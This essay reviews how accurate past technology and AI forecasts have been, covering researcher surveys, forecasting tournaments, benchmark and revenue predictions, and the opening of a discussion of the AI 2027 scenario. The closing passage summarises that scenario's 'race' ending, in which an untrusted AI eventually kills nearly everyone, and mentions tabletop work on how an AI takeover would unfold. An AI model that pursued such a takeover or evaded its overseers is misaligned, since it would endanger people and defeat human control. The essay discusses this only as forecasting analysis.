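Forecasts of other technologies are easier to check because many of those technologies now exist. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight technologists and futurists grade the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications were correct.

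Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could extrapolate computing's already long trend of growing capability and falling cost. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, writes that anyone who had projected the pace of change in 1966 would have overestimated progress in transport, medicines and new materials, and underestimated it only in electronics. Some predictions failed because they misjudged demand rather than engineering. Kay points out that automated department stores are feasible but that people don't want them.

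Albright's panel had no forecasts of its own to defend, and Kahn and Wiener would probably have rated their forecasts more highly than the panel did. On the blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines puts the accuracy of forecasts by Hines and several colleagues at about 67%, and reports that Kurzweil claimed 78%.

Older forecasts did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little, and specific expertise didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. People were also worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself.

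### How a forecast gets 14% or 89%

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more encouraging result. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about the year 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a split that resembles Albright's.

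A forecast got full marks if the technology existed by 2020. One tested system anywhere in the world was enough, even if no army had bought it. A technology that arrived many years early also counted as a success, so this is a lenient test of how well the forecasts predicted timing.

Kott and Perconti cite a much harder test by Fye and colleagues (2013), in which a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast wait on either side of the stated year. For Simon's twenty-year forecast, that allows six years each way, from 1979 to 1991. Forecasts made up to ten years ahead passed 38% or 39% of the time, and those made eleven or more years ahead passed 14% of the time.

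| Who graded | Which forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled or on its way | Under half |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's hundred, from 1967 | "Good and timely", according to a panel | Under half, but about 80% in computing and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts 11 or more years ahead | The event happened close to the stated year | 14% |
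| Kott and Perconti | Military technology by 2020 | A working system exists somewhere | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | The same statements | The field is active and promising | 89% |

The 89% is the share of forecasts that got the direction right, while the 14% is the share that also got the date right. This difference in grading probably explains much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it because the sets of forecasts also differ.

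Hindsight and loose wording raise scores in less obvious ways. The Army scientists often had to guess what a brief, vague statement from the 1990s meant, and people who know what was built tend to read such a statement as describing it. Kott and Perconti threw out the vaguest statements, but they also removed the caveats from the rest, so "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". Hedged forecasts were therefore scored as if they were firm, whether they turned out right or wrong.

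Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, a limitation they stress. A cautious forecaster can score well by making only safe predictions, such as that a drone will carry a laser designator. None of these studies compares the forecasters with people making simple guesses, so nobody knows how much of the 76% took skill. In their 2025 paper for NATO's defence college, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, the headline figure became "76% or better".

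If the record of computing forecasts is the right comparison, AI forecasters deserve more trust than most. The comparison is reasonable for narrow claims, such as the prediction that AI will complete longer programming tasks next year. It fits AGI less well, because AGI is more like a hundred of Kahn and Wiener's innovations arriving at once than like any one of them.

### Why errors grow with distance

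Counting hits and misses can't show how uncertain a particular forecast is. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated that uncertainty for forecasts of technology costs, which often fall by a roughly constant percentage a year.

They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Suppose a technology gets 10% cheaper in a typical year, and then a lucky breakthrough makes it 25% cheaper in one year. In a random walk, the next year's change starts from the new, lower cost, so the breakthrough has a lasting effect, as bad luck would. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, the cost would return to that line and the effect would disappear.

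A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extrapolates it *h* years ahead. With the error measured in units of the technology's typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is:

((*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3)) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* in the second bracket comes from shocks piling up between now and then. The *h*²/*m* comes from having got the drift slightly wrong, an error that repeats every year. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well, and it hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Taking the square root gives the typical size of an error:

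| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes to go on | With 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon, *h*, equals the length of the data, *m*. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, most of its error therefore comes from the estimated growth rate. METR's faster trend, which starts in 2024, rests on less than three years of data. If time horizons behave like costs, which nobody has shown, error in the growth rate would already dominate a forecast from that trend for 2030.

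Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from various points in the past, using only the data available up to each point. Errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Forecast errors matched the formula once it allowed for this pattern.

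The solar panel forecast used 33 yearly price changes, which averaged a fall of about 10% a year, and a 2013 price of 82 cents per watt. Its middle estimate for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. One standard deviation of that error equals about ten years of progress, so even with three decades of data and a method with a tested error rate, we can't predict to within a decade when solar panels will reach a given price.

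Technologies that improve faster also have bigger shocks, in almost the same proportion. The forecast error at a given number of years ahead, measured in years of progress, is therefore about the same for fast and slow trends. But a fast trend reaches the threshold sooner, while the errors are still small.

The test slightly overstates how well extrapolation works, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out. Also, at horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be a bit slower than the trend predicted.

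Using a second method doesn't help much. Some forecasters extrapolate a product's cost from how much of it the world has made, instead of from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors are usually similar in size and direction. That is one more reason not to be very reassured when the AI Futures Project's three methods give similar dates.

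### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published a paper that repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet network companies, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold a year. Executives, officials and investors quoted the figure for years. Late in 2000 the head of Level 3, another network company, told financial analysts that the supply of optical fibre in the United States couldn't possibly keep up.

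Internet traffic was actually doubling about once a year, as the AT&T mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth*, using data up to early 2001. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold in four years, compared with about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. Traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, and people kept quoting that rate long after growth had slowed. According to Odlyzko, UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the internet.

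A few minutes of multiplication would have shown that the claim was false. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, or nearly 17 million-fold in the six years to the end of 2000. Odlyzko divided the resulting traffic among a generous estimate of 500 million users and got 1.5 million bits per second per user, around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

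In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network engineers' mailing list whether they had believed the claim at the time. Newcomers often had, because their own small companies were growing that fast. Engineers at the big networks could see by the late 1990s that it was false but kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues and some because it helped them when they asked for money. When Odlyzko told managers at AT&T's own internet service that total internet traffic was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed. Their traffic was quadrupling, so they were gaining market share, but the belief that they were losing it had helped them get a bigger budget.

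The result was a glut of unused fibre and many bankrupt companies. But the forecast was right about the direction. Doubling every year was still faster than any other communications service had grown, and Odlyzko thought that at this rate the industry's usual 25-year contracts for cable capacity would be useful for only about three years. A planner who ignored the internet because the growth figures were exaggerated would also have made a mistake.

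### The solar panels that kept beating the forecast

Official forecasters made the opposite error with solar power and underestimated its growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The outlooks from 2002 to 2010 predicted that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed. The world added 50. The 2018 outlook predicted that yearly additions would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), but in 2024 the world added about 600.

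*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how this kept happening. Each year the IEA moved its starting point up to the latest figure and drew a roughly flat line from there. It replied to critics that these scenarios only show where current policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair point about the label, but many readers used them as forecasts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie also predicted too little growth. In 2019 it expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but PV Tech reports that the industry passed this level in 2020.

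Solar power offers a test of whether simple extrapolation would have done better. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades. At that rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The IEA's high-renewables scenario had solar panels producing 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Melodie de l'Epine (2025), of the IEA's research programme on solar panels, estimated in November that solar would reach 16% of electricity in 2026, 24 years ahead of that scenario.

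The trend line was also wrong, but by much less. Electricity is about 40% of the world's energy use, so 16% of electricity is only about 6% of energy, well short of the 20% the trend line predicted for next year. The trend line passed 6% in about 2023, so by this rough conversion it was about three years early, while the experts were more than two decades late.

The extrapolation's error is likely to grow. Total solar capacity grew by around 36% in 2024, but if the world adds 1,000 gigawatts in 2030, as de l'Epine expects, growth will have fallen below 20% by then. The IEA now forecasts 3,600 gigawatts of new solar between 2025 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That averages 600 gigawatts a year over six years, so the IEA is again forecasting that annual additions will stay near their latest level, though this time it might be right.

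### Which of the two does AI resemble?

The internet forecasters took their growth rate from a spurt of less than two years and had almost no measurements. The solar forecasters had decades of good measurements but kept assuming that growth was about to stop. METR's public measurements of AI time horizons go back to 2019, a much better record than UUNET's but far shorter than solar's. The speed-up since 2024 has lasted slightly longer than the internet's spurt. The solar case is a good argument against assuming that AI progress will level off just because it has been fast, and the internet case against treating the fastest recent rate as permanent.

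Odlyzko's multiplication is worth doing for AI too. A time horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months would, after six years, be about 3 million hours, or 1,600 years of one person's work. The size of that number doesn't refute the forecast, because a time horizon has no obvious ceiling like the one that modem speeds put on internet traffic. A more useful check is to do the same multiplication for what the trend depends on, such as chips, electricity and money, and ask whether anyone could supply that much.

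## Checking the record: surveys and tournaments

Since 2016, several groups have asked large numbers of people to forecast AI progress and have kept all the answers. Their records are better evidence than a collection of famous predictions, because nobody chose which forecasts to keep after seeing how they turned out. Most of the short-range questions were also precise enough that their answers are now clear.

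### The surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who also found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's data. AI Impacts asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when they expect various things to become possible. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

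The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then averages the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061 in the first survey and in 2060 in the second, six years later. In the third survey, one year after that, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

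The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation for the 13-year shift, though researchers' answers about particular tasks hardly changed. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, and on average the expected date came only one year earlier. For 11 of the tasks it got later. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT may also have changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of any specific problem.

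Researchers' answers depend even more on the format of the question than on the year of the survey. AI Impacts gave half the researchers fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format gets more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is still probably real, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 that the two formats together gave in 2022. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) adds that fitting curves to the answers and averaging those curves both involve judgement calls.

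Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts has tried to limit this by contacting everyone it can find, paying them to answer and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares those who answered with those who didn't. The largest relevant difference it found was that researchers who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer. Those who did answer expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than other respondents, so a perfectly representative survey would have given a slightly earlier date, not a later one. Grace still recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

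### Every task and every occupation

A smaller group in the 2023 survey answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. Their answers produced the 2116 date for full automation mentioned earlier, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap also appeared in 2016, when the median answer to the occupations question was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

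The 69 years should not include the time companies would need to put the machines to work, because AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation immediately or very soon afterwards.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. Or the occupations group may have had more time to think of difficulties, since before giving a date they had to say when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well answer more cautiously than someone who has read the words "every task". This doesn't tell us which group was closer to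 the truth, but anyone who quotes only one of the dates is choosing, perhaps unknowingly, an answer that depends on how the question was worded.

The jobs that people most often named as the last to go were in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions. Healthcare workers got 56.

### The mathematics miss

AI Impacts also asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In 2023 the answer was 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The median for the same kind of problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), so the expected date had, if anything, moved later despite another year of progress.

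In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers had also expected AI to take 22 years from 2023 to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and that forecast looks about as bad.

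A median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers ruled out 2026, and any one forecast can be unlucky. Still, forecasters outside the survey were also too slow, if less dramatically so:

- On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a crowd of only 17 people had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Their question was stricter, since it required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.
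- A panel of experts surveyed in 2025 gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The most optimistic quarter of the panel put the 2040 figure at 81% or more and the least optimistic quarter at 30% or less.
- Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

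Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight would have led to the same expectation, since the great open problems are the standard example of insight. The gap turned out narrower, probably in part because a computer can check a proof. An AI that can make thousands of attempts and find out which worked may be able to replace a good deal of insight with grind. That would make mathematics an unusually favourable subject for AI, and a poor guide to research where answers are harder to check.

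### Professional forecasters did no better

AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, and skilled forecasters might do better. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict AI's scores on several tests, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. A commenter on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* noted that progress on MATH in the first year was far faster than the contestants had predicted.

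The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had results.

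Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a group of educated members of the public. On AI, the superforecasters and experts both predicted too little progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* lists tests on which they underestimated progress, including MATH, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the comprehension of long texts. Superforecasters had given AI about a 9% chance of reaching the MATH scores it had achieved by 2025, and experts about 21%. Superforecasters had also given a 2% chance, and experts 9%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

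The same improvement in language models drove all the scores, so these misses are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. But the forecasters weren't cautious about all technology, since they expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters matched the experts overall but did worse on AI, so their record in other subjects was not much help here.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

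The people in the tournament had to forecast up to three years ahead. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast one year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most of the 421 participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group should therefore have been more likely than almost any other large group to expect too much from AI in 2025.

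| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
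| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The table gives two starting scores for some benchmarks because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the program a contestant starts with and 1 is the score of a human expert.

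The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. That is a good result given how fast scores were changing. It is slightly weaker than it looks because the RE-Bench score came from one model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have done better. Some participants also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible.

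Some people expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a high score would suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. They expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench Verified, because it features in so many product announcements. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning was sound and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't end up nearer 90%.

Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher AI test scores than the other participants did, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could be chance. This makes sense if people disagree about AGI partly because they disagree about what the tests mean. A person can expect AI to ace every test next year and still expect AGI to take decades.

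Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. But many participants said they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused the yearly rate at the end of 2025 with the total for the year, but found little sign of this in their explanations.

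The participants also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Things with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so the last forecast alone isn't much of a mistake, but the reasoning behind it was partly wrong. Many participants were right, as far as Epoch AI knows, that AI wouldn't invent a truly new threat. But they also didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which it did, and that help was enough for the higher rating.

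Public concern about AI was the only thing these AI enthusiasts clearly overestimated. Some thought job losses and safety worries would push AI up the list of national problems, but most of them probably just picked a small round number.

### A panel surveyed every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the most ambitious exercise of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since summer 2025 it has sent monthly questions to AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the aim is to find out what these groups believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. In the first results, the median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did, according to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

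Some of the panel's forecasts soon proved wrong. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI models would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that that number was based on only 15 hard problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The rise from 7% to 33% was therefore a gain of four problems for the best model and of two for AI as a whole. The forecast was still much too low, and Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems.

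From 20 April to 11 May 2026 the panel answered questions about METR's time horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, a level the median forecasts implied would take nearly eight months to reach.

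The experts' median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their other answer. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 hours to 8, but the experts apparently expected the first step to take eight months and the second at least three years. Some of them may have expected the trend to flatten, but medians can also be inconsistent because people answer each question separately. At any of the growth rates METR has measured, the horizon would go from Mythos's level to eight hours by early 2027.

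### The panel's date for AGI

In the same survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI strictly. In every occupation that isn't mainly physical, it had to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical work better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. It also had to be available to buy and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

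The 2050 date is conditional. The experts first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens at all, and the median was 2050. An 80% chance that it happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in the second half of the 2050s. These estimates are rough, since the two medians may come from different people. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

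The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds faster than the experts. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute observed that when the two groups disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. By the following spring, the superforecasters predicted earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

Both groups also expected AI to matter more than they had nine months earlier. They rated its effect by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

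### What the 23% meant

The panel's most quoted early result was that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but nobody had asked them for that probability. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer.

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each as the best description of what had happened. This indirect question is useful because "rapid progress" can't be measured directly, but a vote gives a definite result, so the organisers can reward whoever predicted it best.

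But two people can give the same answer for very different reasons. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, and so answer 25%. Another might see a 25% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. The second expert's expected share is also 25%, but only the second expert believes there is a 25% chance of rapid progress.

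Late in 2025, critics including the blogger titotal raised this issue. A team member at first defended the original wording, arguing that panel votes are an accepted way to settle questions with no objective answer. The Forecasting Research Institute then changed its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, now gives the result as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger's summary from December 2025 still describes the result as a 23% chance.

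Critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow". The team replied that "best description" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. That works for recording votes, but people probably predict faster progress when the slowest option is already ambitious. The AGI question in the 2026 survey avoided the first problem by asking for an actual probability, that a majority would agree.

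### Two forecasters grade themselves

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and in October 2026 published a scorecard of the forecasts he had made for it and elsewhere:

| Question | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by the spring, and on track according to Todd |
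| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July |

Todd had been more bullish than most of the panel, but results on the two tests were still far above Todd's forecasts. Revenue, however, may turn out lower than forecast. The panel's superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

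Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. The first is that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast trend continued.

The other is a mistake about how test scores rise. Todd had treated a gain from 2% to 4% as two points, much like a gain from 10% to 12%. It is closer to a gain from 10% to 20%. The log-odds in METR's curve show why. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of success, and repeated doubling raises a score slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. FrontierMath scores fit this pattern well. The rise from 2% to 41% during 2025 was about five doublings of the odds, and the rise from 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026 was about four and a half. The odds rose fairly steadily, even though the percentages would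 have looked like two surprising leaps.

Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, made ten predictions for 2026 alongside the time-horizon forecast that proved too low so quickly. In each of five areas, Cotra named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published the results as they stood on 13 August:

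| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Done? | Task with a 20% chance | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
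| Game design | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst that sell | Probably | Make a story game as good as specific favourites of Cotra's | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably |

Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December. By mid-August about four were, if we count the "probably" and the "arguably" as done. With four and a half months left, this suggests only that Cotra's forecasts were somewhat low or about right. Ten predictions are too few to tell which, especially as AI models did much of the scoring.

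Mathematics was well ahead of what Cotra expected. The "arguably" applies only because AI could find the proofs but might not explain them well enough for a journal. Logistics was roughly on track, but the wedding was nowhere near on track. Cotra thought poor reliability and judgement would be a real handicap in a project of that size.

### Do the questions favour whatever rises fastest?

Cotra chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and admits that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. The same is true of most questions in these exercises. A forecasting question needs a clear answer on a known date, and an automatically scored test provides one, but AI companies can also use such a test to train their models.

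Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that test designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models, not to compare AI with people. A test is useless for showing progress if today's models already score 90%, so new tests start with low scores that can only rise. Hong and colleagues instead gave AI their own office work at Epoch AI, including graphic design and research planning, to be judged by the standards they apply to people. The best models met about 65% of the requirements. In February 2026, AI had failed every task that one of their colleagues gave it from his job, but those tasks were different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

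This bias in the questions would explain why the record contains so many steep curves, but not why people underestimated them. Forecasters knew which tests they were forecasting and could have allowed for easy scoring and for companies training to the test. The AI Digest participants did so and came close on most of the tests, but the tournament's superforecasters did not.

The low revenue forecasts are also hard to explain as a result of choosing convenient questions. No one trains a model on revenue, it depends on customers who could stop paying, and two different groups forecast it far too low. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was also underestimated, though by less. According to Todd, most of the panel expected 4% by the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%.

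The forecasters have been right so far about the economy as a whole, but this was easy to predict. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Nine of the eleven questions in the AI Digest survey were about test scores or OpenAI's own risk ratings. The other two were about revenue, which its forecasters underestimated, and public concern, which they overestimated.

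## Checking the record: the AI 2027 scenario and company leaders

Most survey and tournament forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies predicted much faster progress, and some of the dates they gave have now passed.

### A scenario with dates in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes the next few years as if they had already happened. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that are clumsy in mid-2025. It fully automates programming by early 2027, then sets its AI to work on AI research. Research accelerates, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues with an AI it can't trust, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops and rebuilds the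 AI so that people can oversee it.

The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the period that would follow from it, continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that plenty of people had warned of an AI takeover without working through what one would look like. Kokotajlo had tried the method alone in 2021. He got many things wrong in that scenario, but he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT.

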